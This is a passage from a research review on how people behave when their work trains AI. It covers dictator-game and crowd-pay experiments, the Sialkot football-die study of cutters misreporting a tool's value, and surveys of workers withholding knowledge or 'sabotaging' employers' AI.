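Sharing control with one other person had nearly the same effect as sharing it with 99. If this holds outside the laboratory, cutting a pool of raters from 10,000 to 100 would probably not make the remaining raters feel much more responsible. Making one person solely responsible for a decision might have a larger effect, as when a developer asks a single expert to write the rubric for a prompt.

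Dictators also tended to be more selfish if they expected the other contributors to be selfish. For each additional selfish decision they predicted, out of three, their own share of selfish choices was about 9 points higher. This may only mean that people expect others to be like themselves, the tendency Prelec's payment method relies on.

### Which data are distorted?

People with little influence produced more selfish data in the Frankfurt experiments. This seems consistent with the economic models of workers who train their replacement, in which such people have little reason to distort their data, unless the generous data were the honest ones.

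All the Frankfurt dictators knew they were training an algorithm, so the experiments don't show how they would have behaved otherwise. The dictators with full control may have been the ones behaving unusually. Klockmann and colleagues note that these dictators put some weight on the receiver's pay even when the receiver was already earning more, which such experiments don't usually find. Treiman, Ho and Kool also found that people insisted on fairness more than usual when they were training an AI. If training had the same effect in Frankfurt, sharing control brought people closer to their ordinary behaviour, and the more selfish data reflected that behaviour more accurately.

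Developers who want to predict how people will behave may therefore do better to collect small contributions from many people and avoid reminding them that an AI is learning. If the aim is to teach an AI how it ought to behave, people who feel responsible for the result may be a better source of data. Klockmann and colleagues favour making individual responsibility explicit, and also suggest building ethical rules into the system instead of only combining people's choices.

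### What the games leave out

These experiments show that people's behaviour can change when they know an AI is learning from them, when they might suffer from its decisions, and when they feel responsible for it. The changes mostly looked admirable, perhaps because the games offered an obvious way to be fair. But people don't always try to make AI better. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

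The small payments also limit how far the results apply to people with a lot to lose. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved, so their participants might have been less willing to give up $500 than 5 cents. The Frankfurt sums were larger, but still only a few euros per decision.

Participants in these games had no job at risk and no professional skill to protect. They chose between two options on a screen, so they had no special knowledge to withhold. The choices had no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether a stake makes people's feedback less accurate.

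Some participants in these experiments would earn more if the AI made fair offers, and others if it favoured dictators, but none would earn less because the AI had become good at their work. The evidence is therefore more relevant to people who want an AI to behave in a certain way than to people who fear it will replace them.

Researchers could study the fear of replacement by paying people to solve difficult puzzles while an AI learned from recordings of their methods. In a second round, the better the AI had learned, the more of the paid puzzles it would take over. A control group would lose a fixed number of puzzles, however well the AI performed. If the fear of replacement makes people withhold knowledge, the control group's recordings should be more useful.

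The researchers could also vary whether each AI learns from one person or a hundred. In the model by Cullen and colleagues, people withhold much less when others can supply the same knowledge. But many of the people who rejected unfair offers had nothing to gain from the AI they were training. If workers also act on principle, they might hold back even when a hundred others are teaching the same AI.

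## Field experiments on pay, effort and misreporting

Researchers have also run randomised experiments on real paid work. Several tested whether money makes crowd workers on Mechanical Turk more careful. Another took place in Pakistani football factories, where workers had information their employers needed and stood to lose by sharing it.

### Early experiments on crowd pay

In the first of two experiments reported in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had Mechanical Turk workers put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. The researchers assigned each worker to one of three pay levels without saying so. Watts said the task was "actually quite difficult to do when the traffic is moving slowly", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. Better-paid workers did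 more of the work but were no more accurate.

Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, in which workers judged the task's worth by the pay they were offered. Better-paid workers thought the task was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others.

How the researchers paid workers mattered more than how much. In the second experiment, workers searched for words hidden in grids of letters. Some earned money for each word they found, while others earned money only for completing a puzzle. This quota produced better work at a lower cost. It would be hard to copy in labelling, because a rater can complete a batch of comparisons just by clicking, whereas a worker has to find the words to complete a puzzle.

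Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), using workers who answered questions about the content of a website. Most of the schemes made little difference. Of the four that tied pay to performance, only the one that cut workers' pay when they disagreed with others clearly improved the answers. Workers also did better when the researchers asked them to predict their peers' answers and attached money to the result, as in Prelec's truth serum. Questions about a website usually have right answers, so agreement was a fairer test of care than it would be on questions of taste.

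### When a bonus makes people more careful

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tried to explain why earlier results had been mixed. In their first experiment, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling errors. The base payment was $0.50. After accepting the job, some workers learned they would get another $1 if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Others learned they would get the $1 whatever they did, and the rest heard nothing about a bonus.

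Half of the workers also received a guarantee of payment if they found at least one typo. The guarantee mattered because a client on Mechanical Turk can reject work, which leaves the worker unpaid and with a lower approval rating.

| Typos found, compared with $0.50 and no guarantee | No guarantee | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 1.5 fewer |
| $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | about the same |
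| $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | no clear difference from the cell to the left |

Raising the flat payment made workers more careful in this experiment, which wouldn't happen in the simple model of a rater paid per label. Ho and colleagues suggest that crowd workers treat every payment as partly dependent on performance because they fear rejection, so a higher payment gives them more to lose. It fits this explanation that workers with no bonus found fewer typos when they knew their pay was guaranteed.

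But the reported differences imply that workers whose pay was guaranteed still found about 1.5 more typos when they were offered an extra flat dollar, which fear of rejection alone would not predict. Perhaps these workers thought the guarantee covered only the first $0.50, or they tried harder for a client who paid well.

In a second task, the researchers tested whether gratitude for unexpected pay improved work. Workers judged whether each of 20 pairs of pictures was identical. The researchers invited 800 people, 200 for each of four pay schemes. Workers who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did about as well as those who accepted $0.50 and then got a surprise $1, so the surprise made no clear difference. Both groups did better than workers who earned only $0.50. In an earlier experiment on the freelance site oDesk, however, people who expected $3 an hour and then received $4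 worked better than people who had expected $4 all along. Those jobs lasted three hours, compared with about nine minutes here, so contractors may respond to a surprise raise even if crowd workers don't.

Workers who could earn the extra $1 only by judging 80% of the pairs correctly did best. In the proofreading task, the performance bonus worked no better than the flat one, but about 47% of the workers earned it, so the average cost was $0.97 a worker instead of $1.50. Each extra typo found cost about $0.36 with the performance bonus and $0.77 with the flat one.

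Hiring a second proofreader might be better value than either. If each worker finds a random 10 of the 20 typos, a second worker, at $0.50, would find on average five of the ten that the first one missed. Real proofreaders tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the second worker would find fewer than that.

### Why the size and wording of the bonus matter

In further proofreading tests, a bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, while larger ones helped. Across the amounts tested, each extra $1 went with 1.4 more typos, although the gains levelled off as bonuses grew. A simplified version of the formula in Ho and colleagues' paper shows why a small bonus can fail:

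worker's gain = base pay × chance of getting it + bonus × chance of getting it − cost of the effort

Suppose a worker values the extra effort of careful work at $0.30. Careful work raises the chance of receiving the $0.50 base payment from 90% to 100%, and the chance of earning a bonus from 20% to 60%. With a $0.05 bonus, it earns the worker an extra $0.07 on average, which is less than the effort costs. With a $1 bonus, it earns an extra $0.45. Careful work pays off once the bonus exceeds about $0.63.

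This helps reconcile the earlier studies. Shaw and his co-authors offered a bonus of only $0.03 on top of a base payment of $0.30. A team led by Ming Yin found no difference between bonuses of $0.04 and $0.32, but the base payment was $0.01. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base, and every worker was offered one, so the study couldn't show whether bonuses helped at all. Mason and Watts gave workers extra instructions, which may have fixed their idea of how good the work had to be. More pay would then have given them no reason to aim higher.

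The wording of the target also changed the results. The article had 20 typos, so a bonus for finding 25% of the typos that others found was roughly the same offer as a bonus for finding five. Yet workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more typos than workers with the target of five. By subtraction, those with the target of five found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus, though this gap may be due to chance. They didn't stop reading earlier, so they weren't just quitting after the fifth typo. Percentage targets between 25% and 75% worked about equally well, while a 100% target brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

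A developer could conclude from this that raters should be told there is a standard but not exactly what it is. That would also make it harder for raters to do just enough to pass, which is the weakness of threshold bonuses in the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues. But some of the extra effort comes from workers' worry that they won't be paid.

Santy and colleagues warn that heavy use of financial rewards can backfire by replacing people's own interest in a task. They cite an experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Children who had been promised a reward drew less in their free time once the rewards stopped, and their rewarded drawings were rated slightly worse. By contrast, the proofreaders did better work for larger bonuses. But they did one short job for strangers, which was unlikely to reveal a loss of interest that builds up over months of rating.

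### Tasks where trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues also tried bonuses on two kinds of transcription. All four tasks offered the same $0.50 base payment and $1 bonus.

| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the performance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 typos a minute | 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing 20 pairs of pictures | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct pairs a minute | More correct pairs than under any other scheme |
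| Transcribing two handwritten passages | 220 | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing ten clips of heavily accented speech | 400 | No | No clear effect |

The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the words correctly, which left little room for improvement. The speech was hard, and workers without a bonus transcribed only 75.4% of the words correctly. Those with a bonus did no better, and may have reached the limit of their ability.

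The researchers call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder, and argue that performance pay works only on such tasks. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four tasks. To check whether a task is effort-responsive, they recommend a small trial at flat pay to see whether people who take longer do better. However, slower workers may also differ from faster ones in ways other than effort.

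If the argument is right, a bonus should help a rater check a long answer for factual mistakes, a task much like proofreading. It should help less with choosing between two jokes. It should do almost nothing for a rater who can't follow a mathematical proof, so the developer would do better to spend the money on hiring a mathematician.

The trial would be harder to interpret if it were run today. In 2015, a worker who spent longer on an article was probably reading it, but a rater can now paste the task into a chatbot and leave the page open long enough to seem to have read it. A bonus for accuracy could encourage this if the chatbot is more accurate than the rater, and the developer would then get the chatbot's judgment instead of the human judgment it paid for.

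### A cutting tool that paid the owner and cost the worker

The crowd workers' only reason to leave a typo unreported was the effort of looking for it, while workers in the football factories of Sialkot had more reason to hide information.

Sialkot makes about 30 million footballs a year. Most have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. Cutters stamp these out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Unlike hexagons, pentagons leave gaps when packed together, and even experienced cutters wasted 20–24% of a sheet when cutting them. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) describe a die they designed after a paid consultant had failed to find any improvement. It packs the pentagons more tightly, so a standard sheet yields about 272 instead of 250.

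The new die saved only about 1% of the cost of a ball, but profit margins were around 8%. At the median firm, the saving was worth about a tenth of profits, or $413 a month, and would repay all the costs of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed a cutter at each one how to use it. Another 18 firms received $300 in cash, and 79 received nothing. The researchers expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly, and planned to study how it spread to the others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One firm outside the 35 had also made more than 1,000, a large manufacturer that had bought 32 of the dies.

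The obstacle seems to have been how firms paid their cutters. In 79 of the 85 firms that answered the first survey, cutters earned a piece rate, typically about 1.5 US cents a ball, and gained nothing by saving leather. The new die also slowed them down, and in later tests they took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet, compared with the usual 2 minutes 15 seconds. Each sheet yielded more pentagons, so the time per pentagon rose by about 17%. If pentagons account for a third of cutting time, as the researchers assumed, a cutter's hourly earnings would fall by about 5%.

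Cutters couldn't have known that the loss would be so small. If the new die had doubled the time needed to cut pentagons, they would have lost a quarter of their hourly earnings. Even then, the median firm could have compensated them in full for about 0.15% of its costs, while saving 0.98% on materials. Both sides could have gained, but the firms hardly ever changed cutters' pay. Unusually, the large manufacturer that bought its own dies already paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a performance bonus, so slower cutting threatened their income less.

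### What the cutters told the owners

Ten months after handing out the dies, the researchers asked the firms that weren't using them why not. Ten of the 18 that replied said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use them. But a cutter can refuse to use a tool without lying about it. The best evidence of lying comes from the research team's notes.

One owner believed the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter privately told the team he could get 10 to 12. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter said "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner then had him cut a sheet on the spot, and he produced 275 pentagons in 2 minutes 25 seconds. The firm later adopted the die.

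A survey of owners suggests that cutters' advice mattered more widely. Ten of 22 owners said they had consulted their head cutter about the die. All three firms whose cutters recommended it adopted it, while four of the six whose cutters advised against it did not. But owners gave these accounts long after the event, and the survey doesn't show that cutters lied, since some may sincerely have thought the die was a bad idea.

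One reason owners listened to cutters, despite the cutters' obvious interest in the answer, is that the cutters' advice had been useful before. In 1994 a die that cut two pentagons at once arrived in Sialkot. It sped up the work, so piece-rate cutters gained too. All 14 owners who could remember how quickly they adopted it said they had done so within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance.

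Atkin and colleagues model this mixture of shared and conflicting interests. A new tool may be faster, which benefits both the owner and the cutter. It may be slower and save no money, which benefits neither, or slower but save money, which benefits only the owner. The cutter praises the first kind and criticises the other two. An owner who follows this advice makes the right choice about the first two kinds but wrongly turns down the third, because the owner can't tell from a bad report whether the tool is useless or merely bad for the cutter.

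### Paying for a demonstration

By September 2013, 31 of the 35 firms were still in business, and the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. They reminded every firm about the die, told it about an easier version and offered another demonstration. In one group, they also explained the conflict of interest to each owner and offered bonuses to one cutter and one printer. The cutter could earn $150 and the printer $120, about a month's pay each, by showing the owner within a month that they could use the new die properly. The researchers included the printer because the panels had to be printed slightly differently. The cutter's target was 272 pentagons in three minutes, though the researchers allowed a little leeway without telling anyone.

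| | Bonus offered | No bonus offered |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15 | 16 |
| Already using the die | 2 | 3 |
| Not yet using it | 13 | 13 |
| Of these, accepted the bonus | 8 | – |
| Of these, adopted the die within six months | 5 | 0 |

Atkin and colleagues estimate that offering the bonus made firms 32 percentage points more likely to be using the die. The estimate fell to 27 points after about a year because one firm in the other group had also adopted the die.

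These figures depend on very few firms. Suppose the bonus made no difference, and five of the 26 firms not yet using the die were going to adopt it anyway. The chance that all five would fall in the bonus group is about 2%. In a more thorough check, the researchers considered all 25,872,000 ways they could have assigned the firms. None would have produced a larger effect in the first six months. After a year, about 6% would have, or 12% under a stricter definition of adoption. The bonus probably worked, but nobody can say with much confidence how large its effect would be elsewhere.

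It is also hard to be sure why the payment worked. It might have covered the cost of switching, but the researchers calculate that firms passing up such large savings must have had hidden costs far above the $320 on offer, unless they were nearly certain that the die didn't work. If owners gave it even a 5% chance of working, a subsidy of this size should have raised adoption by only about 10 percentage points. A reminder doesn't explain the result either, because the other group also got one. The researchers couldn't entirely rule out that owners took the payment as a sign of the researchers' confidence in the die.

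Besides the bonus, participating firms got sheets for their workers to practise on, and their owners heard an explanation of why a cutter might dislike the die. Some of the adoption may therefore have come from practice or from the owner's new suspicion, as well as from the cutter's greater willingness to show what the die could do.

Five of the 15 firms offered the bonus declined to take part. In one, the cutter himself refused because he expected the owner to pay him nothing for the extra panels. He said the bonus was "not worth all the tensions in future".

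### From cutting dies to AI training

The nearest counterpart to a Sialkot cutter is an employee who tries out an AI tool and tells a manager whether it is any good. Like the cutter, the employee knows the work better than the manager does and may earn less if the tool succeeds. A bad report may likewise mean either that the tool is poor or that it threatens the person testing it. If the developer also trains the tool on these reports, false criticism could make the tool worse as well as delay its use.

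The experiment is weaker evidence about workers who withhold knowledge while an AI learns from them. The cutters gave advice about a finished tool, so their advice could not reduce the number of pentagons it cut. The owner could test the tool by timing it on one sheet, but an employer has no such quick test for knowledge missing from an AI's training records.

The cutters also had less at stake. The die threatened part of a cutter's income but not his job, and demand for cutters might even have risen slightly. A month's pay was enough for most of those offered it, but somebody training a replacement would probably want much more. In the worked example of Gans and Landry's model, the completion bonus was $5,000, nearly five months' wages.

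Individual cutters had unusually large influence in Sialkot. The median firm had about two, so what one cutter told the owner could decide what the owner did. A crowd rater is one of thousands, but the only specialist reviewing a company's AI tool is in much the same position as a head cutter.

Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, concludes in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that employers who want truthful advice about new technology may have to give workers a share of the benefits. When the researchers asked owners in Sialkot why pay didn't depend on using the die, six of 18 said that workers would come to expect more such payments. Cutters mostly said that it wasn't their place to suggest changes to the pay. The bonus came from outsiders, who paid a third of it in advance, so workers didn't have to rely on the owner's promise. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by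 having a third party hold the money.

It would also need a test as clear as cutting 272 pentagons in three minutes. An employer could test the AI on cases the worker already knows how to solve, and pay a bonus if the AI solves them. But the worker would probably have to help choose the cases, and could leave out any that require a technique they wanted to keep secret.

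## Surveys of workers whose knowledge could train AI

Researchers can survey employees about how they would react if an employer trained AI on records of their work. Such surveys come closer than these experiments to the situation of workers whose skills an AI is learning, but people don't always do what they say they would.

### Two videos about AI at work

Cullen and colleagues, whose model explains why workers might withhold knowledge, also ran a survey experiment in early 2025 with 1,039 full-time US workers recruited through Prolific. The sample was unusual in that 72% managed somebody and 34% were unionised, compared with a unionisation rate of about 10% among all US workers.

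Most participants believed they had information they could withhold from their employer. More than 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer had not documented and would lose if they left. About 59% said their personal AI accounts held work-related prompts that would be useful to their employer.

Each participant then watched one of two animations lasting about two minutes. Both described AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and making slides. The control video presented these as things AI can do, while the treatment video explained that AI can learn them from recordings of workers.

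The treatment video was also more alarming than the control video. It said that employers own this data, that an AI could keep using workers' expertise after they left, and that the AI's owner could share their skills with anyone. The control video was not very reassuring either, since it said that AI needs no sleep or breaks. But the experiment still can't separate the effect of learning how AI is trained from the effect of the more alarming message.

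### What workers said they would refuse

After the video, participants said how willing they would be to share their skills with their employer in each of several ways. The table gives the percentage who were unwilling. Only people who had work-related material in personal accounts answered the questions about messages and prompts.

| Request | Control video | Treatment video | Chance of so large a gap if the videos had the same effect |
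|---|---|---|---|
| Give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% | 24% |
| Document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | 3% |
| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% | 7% |
| Share personal messages about work | 18.2% | 23.9% | 8% |
| Share personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% | 6% |
| Withholding index (each person's average) | 12.8% | 17.2% | 1–2% |

Cullen and colleagues describe the change in the index as a 35% increase in withholding, which means workers were unwilling in about 17 cases out of 100 instead of 13. Given the margin of error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1 to about 8 extra refusals per 100, or 7% to 62%. The evidence is weakest for recorded demonstrations, the request that most resembles making training data.

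Participants stated only what they intended to do, and no employer acted on their answers. Someone who disliked the video could refuse everything without consequences, but an employee who refused a manager might suffer for it. However, a real recording programme might provoke a much stronger reaction than a short animation.

Participants also imagined that their employer was monitoring them and said how they would respond. After the treatment video, an index of intentions to work more slowly, do worse work and avoid monitored systems was 19% higher. The increase was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 6% fall to a 43% rise.

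About two-thirds of the increase came from people who said they would use official chat, shared folders and similar systems less. Their share rose from 18.2% to 22.9%. The share who said they would do worse work barely changed, from 7.5% to 7.7%. This pattern fits Gans and Landry's objection that workers can leave less of a record without producing less. It gives little sign that workers would deliberately do worse work to mislead an AI.

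### Survey answers as training data

The researchers also asked participants to make a decision with real consequences. All the participants earned money by answering surveys on Prolific, and AI models that imitate survey respondents could take some of that work. Cullen and colleagues described a venture to build such a model and asked each participant for permission to use their answers. In the control group, 94.9% agreed, compared with 92.0% of those who had seen the treatment video.

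This 3% fall can't be compared directly with the 35% rise in withholding, because the first figure is a percentage of the people who agreed and the second is a percentage of refusals. Measured the same way as the withholding index, refusals rose by more than half, from 5.1% to 8.0%. The evidence for this effect is weaker, though, since chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in twenty.

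Participants had a real choice about whether to give permission, but the 2025 draft describes no payment for agreeing, so they apparently gave up no money by refusing. The researchers next asked what payment participants would require to take a 100-minute follow-up survey to train the model. They reminded a random half that if a participant's price was too high, the researchers might use other people's data instead.

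| Average payment required | Control video | Treatment video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder about competition | $49.39 | $62.84 | 27% |
| Reminder about competition | $37.38 | $41.60 | 11% |

Neither difference between the videos was statistically significant. The reminder seems to have mattered at least as much as the videos, since it was associated with a price about a quarter lower in the control group. This fits the model's prediction that workers can't charge much for data that others can supply.

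Money was at stake when Cullen and colleagues asked participants for a figure, but the answers may not be their true minimum prices. People who hope to receive the price they name have a reason to ask for more than they would accept. The survey did not use a method that removes this reason, in which researchers draw a price at random and pay it to everyone who asked for less. Under that method, asking for too much only risks losing a job the person would have wanted.

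### When refusing cost $10

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the March 30, 2026 version of the paper reports a stronger test. Half of 971 Prolific participants watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of people's behaviour, including their own survey responses. The other half watched a similar video that left this out. The researchers then offered a $10 bonus for past survey data. Of those who had watched the video about AI learning, 41% turned the offer down, compared with 25% of the other group.

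Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 16 percentage points between groups of this size. These participants gave up real money, so the result is much better evidence of withholding than the stated intentions from 2025. They were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their existing wage.

But survey answers contain personal opinions as well as a skill that somebody might automate, so some people may have refused for privacy reasons. They were also deciding whether to release data that already existed. An employee who wants to keep a technique out of a recording has to change how they work, which takes more effort than declining an offer.

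Oddly, 25% of the control group also refused $10 in this study, whereas only 5% had refused an apparently unpaid request in the earlier one. Perhaps the payment made the data seem more valuable or the request more suspicious, or the wording was different. The overall refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how many workers would withhold data from an employer. The difference between the randomly chosen groups is more informative.

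In an abstract for a March 2026 seminar, Cullen and colleagues emphasise another finding, that workers believe they have substantial freedom to choose how much knowledge to share. If they are right, withholding knowledge may be easy enough to be worthwhile.

### Support for owning one's data

Half of the control group in the 2025 experiment agreed that an employer who pays for work should also own recordings of how it is done, and 14% disagreed. The treatment video raised the share who strongly disagreed from 5.8% to 11.3%.

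Cullen and colleagues then asked the treatment group about three possible policies. Individual ownership of work data was the most popular, with support of about 70% according to the draft's text but 63.8% according to one of its charts. Collective ownership, which protects workers better in the researchers' model, had 46.0% support, and a ban on training AI with work data had 45.7%.

Few people said they would pay for these policies. About 69% would neither take a pay cut to get individual ownership nor need a raise to accept it. On average, participants would give up about 2% of their salary for individual ownership, about 1% for collective ownership and 0.5% for a ban. The pay cuts were hypothetical. Because the control group didn't answer these questions, there is also no way to tell how much of the support came from the video.

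### Sharing with a colleague or with an AI

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether workers' refusal to share knowledge depends on who would receive it, since they may refuse because they find sharing a nuisance. The study recruited professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources, and analysed the answers of 61 of them.

Each participant worked through a realistic problem, such as a customer who wanted a larger discount than the participant could approve. They wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned these responses into a list of reusable knowledge, which the participant could correct. The researchers then asked participants whether an organisation could keep the material for others to use. They told one group that human professionals would use it, and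 the other that AI systems would.

In the first group, 30 of 31 people (97%) agreed, compared with 23 of 30 (77%) in the second. According to the researchers' test, chance would produce a difference this large about 2.6% of the time. If one more person had agreed to share with AI, that figure would have been 5.3%, above the usual 5% threshold. Song and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they asked about adding the material to an actual repository. As in the 2025 experiment, participants lost nothing by refusing.

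People gave other reasons besides fear of replacement. Five people in the AI group and one in the other group raised that fear, including one in the AI group who worried that "you have trained AI to replace your functions". More people in both groups worried that someone would take their knowledge out of context. Some also doubted that AI could handle emotions and nuance, so they may have refused because they expected it to do the job badly.

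People in the AI group said they would be more willing to share if they received credit and could later correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions. Both conditions scored about 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 5 in the other group. To make such control possible, Ekelhart and colleagues suggest recording who supplied each item, for what purpose and what the system made from it, starting when the item enters the system. An employer could then remove an item from a document store or a training set. Removing it wouldn't help much once a model had learned from it, so a right to withdraw would need a deadline before training began.

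### Data workers who expect to be replaced

Contractors who rate and write answers for a living know they are training AI. The Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 for their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Of those workers, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

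The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks. People with complaints about their work may have been more likely to see it and to answer. The respondents worked for 28 firms, but many were at a few large ones, such as Telus and GlobalLogic. The percentages for these 160 people therefore can't be generalised to all US data workers.

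The surveys also measure beliefs, not behaviour. Even respondents who expected AI to take their jobs may have had strong reasons not to risk dismissal. The median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Some had disabilities or caring duties that made other work difficult.

The survey also found more ordinary reasons for poor feedback. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. If the respondents are right, an AI developer could get bad labels even from workers who are trying to be accurate.

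### Do three in ten employees sabotage AI?

The much-repeated claim that about three in ten employees "sabotage" their employer's AI strategy comes from surveys by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. The 2025 survey covered 1,600 US employees and executives, and 31% of the employees admitted to sabotage. The 2026 survey covered 2,400 people in the US, the UK and Europe, half of them senior executives (Fortune, 2026), and the figure was 29%.

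Accounts of the 2025 survey differ on what the 31% had done. The report by Writer and Workplace Intelligence gives refusing to use AI tools or their outputs as an example of sabotage, and TechRepublic presented all of the 31% as people who refused. But Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* describes a broader category, including using unapproved software and failing to report security breaches. It counts refusing AI altogether among the more serious acts, which only about one in ten employees admitted. The Star's *Survey* (2025) also gives a figure of one in ten for acts such as tampering with performance metrics and deliberately producing poor work.

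The definition of sabotage was still broad in 2026. According to City AM's *WRITER Survey Finds 60% of Companies Plan to Lay Off Employees*, it included entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. These acts would affect an employer's training data in very different ways.

| Act counted as sabotage | Possible effect on AI that the employer trains |
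|---|---|
| Refusing to use AI | No record of how this person would correct or use it |
| Using an unapproved AI tool | The employer loses the record, though another company may gain it |
| Putting company information into a public tool | Little direct effect, but a possible leak |
| Failing to report a security breach | Usually none |
| Tampering with performance metrics | Misleading data, if the employer uses the metrics to choose examples or reward the AI |
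| Deliberately producing poor work | Bad examples, if the employer trains on that work |

Only tampering and deliberately poor work would corrupt the data, and about one in ten employees in the 2025 survey admitted to serious acts of this kind. That group seems to include people who only refused to use AI, while other employees may have tampered or done deliberately poor work without admitting it. The surveys also don't establish that employers were training AI on this work, so nobody can estimate from these figures how much training data workers corrupt.

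Some of the "saboteurs" may like AI a great deal. The count includes workers who use a personal chatbot because it is better than the company's, as well as those who want the company's AI to fail. But both groups can deprive the employer of data. Ekelhart and colleagues warn that workers who feel threatened may move their expertise into personal assistants outside the company's control.

Writer has a commercial interest in these results, because a company worried about unapproved tools and reluctant staff may buy a different AI product. The figures may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to check the exact questions before relying on them. Others have repeated the claim more vaguely. In Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026), an executive at Telus Health refers to "a significant number of staff" without giving a percentage.

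### Fear of AI and knowledge hiding

Psychologists called some of this behaviour "knowledge hiding" before employers began training AI on their staff. In *Knowledge Hiding in Organizations* (2012), Catherine Connelly and colleagues defined it as deliberately withholding something that another person has asked for. They distinguished between giving an evasive answer, playing dumb, and offering a reason for not sharing, such as confidentiality. The term does not cover a worker who never mentions a useful trick because nobody asks.

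Recent peer-reviewed research connects this behaviour to AI. Ekelhart and colleagues cite *When Robot Knocks, Knowledge Locks* (2025), by Zhen Liu and colleagues, as evidence of a link between knowledge hiding and insecurity about AI. Song and colleagues cite two 2026 studies. Yi-Bin Li and colleagues examine why working with AI might lead employees to hide knowledge, and Feng Xu and colleagues examine how employees' knowledge sharing and hiding relate to their employer's adoption of AI.

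This research makes withholding more plausible, but a correlation between fear and hiding can have other causes. For example, two companies might have 100 workers each. The first is cutting jobs, and 60 of its workers fear AI. The second is stable, and 20 of its workers fear AI. At the first, 40% of workers hide knowledge, whether or not they fear AI. At the second, 10% do, again regardless of fear. A survey of all 200 workers would find that 33% of those who fear AI hide knowledge, compared with 20% of the rest, even though fear made no difference at either company.

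Cause and effect could also be reversed. Workers who already guard their knowledge, perhaps because they distrust their manager, may be quicker to see AI as a threat. Surveying the same people several times can show whether the fear came first, but not whether something else, such as news of layoffs, caused both the fear and the secrecy.

Even if fear of AI makes people hide what they know from colleagues, they may not hide it from a recording system. A worker can give a colleague an evasive answer and then solve the problem while software records their screen.

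## Audits and reports from contractor platforms and workplaces

Journalists, researchers and labelling firms have documented how people behave when an AI is learning from their work, whereas surveys record what people say they would do. Much of this documentation concerns contractors, who have knowingly agreed to produce training data.

### What contractors produce

AI labs usually find these professionals through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the firms that supply OpenAI, Meta and other developers. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and *New York* magazine, draws on a reporter's interviews with more than 30 people who do this work. Most asked for false names because they feared retaliation.

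According to the feature, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable, except at programming, where a computer can check code by running it. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so labs now pay experts to write rubrics for judging them.

One contractor, whom the feature calls Katya, was a marketing writer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. An AI interviewed her for Mercor, and she agreed to a background check and monitoring software on her laptop. She then joined several hundred people writing questions that a chatbot user might ask, each with an ideal answer and a detailed rubric. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

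Some contractors write out their reasoning step by step in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Others act out an imaginary workplace. For example, a team of consultants might produce a hundred or more emails, presentations and forecasts for an invented mining company that is considering a move into data centres, and a second team then uses the documents to set tasks for a model. An AI trained on this material learns from professionals acting out their jobs, who may leave out habits they don't notice or wouldn't show a client.

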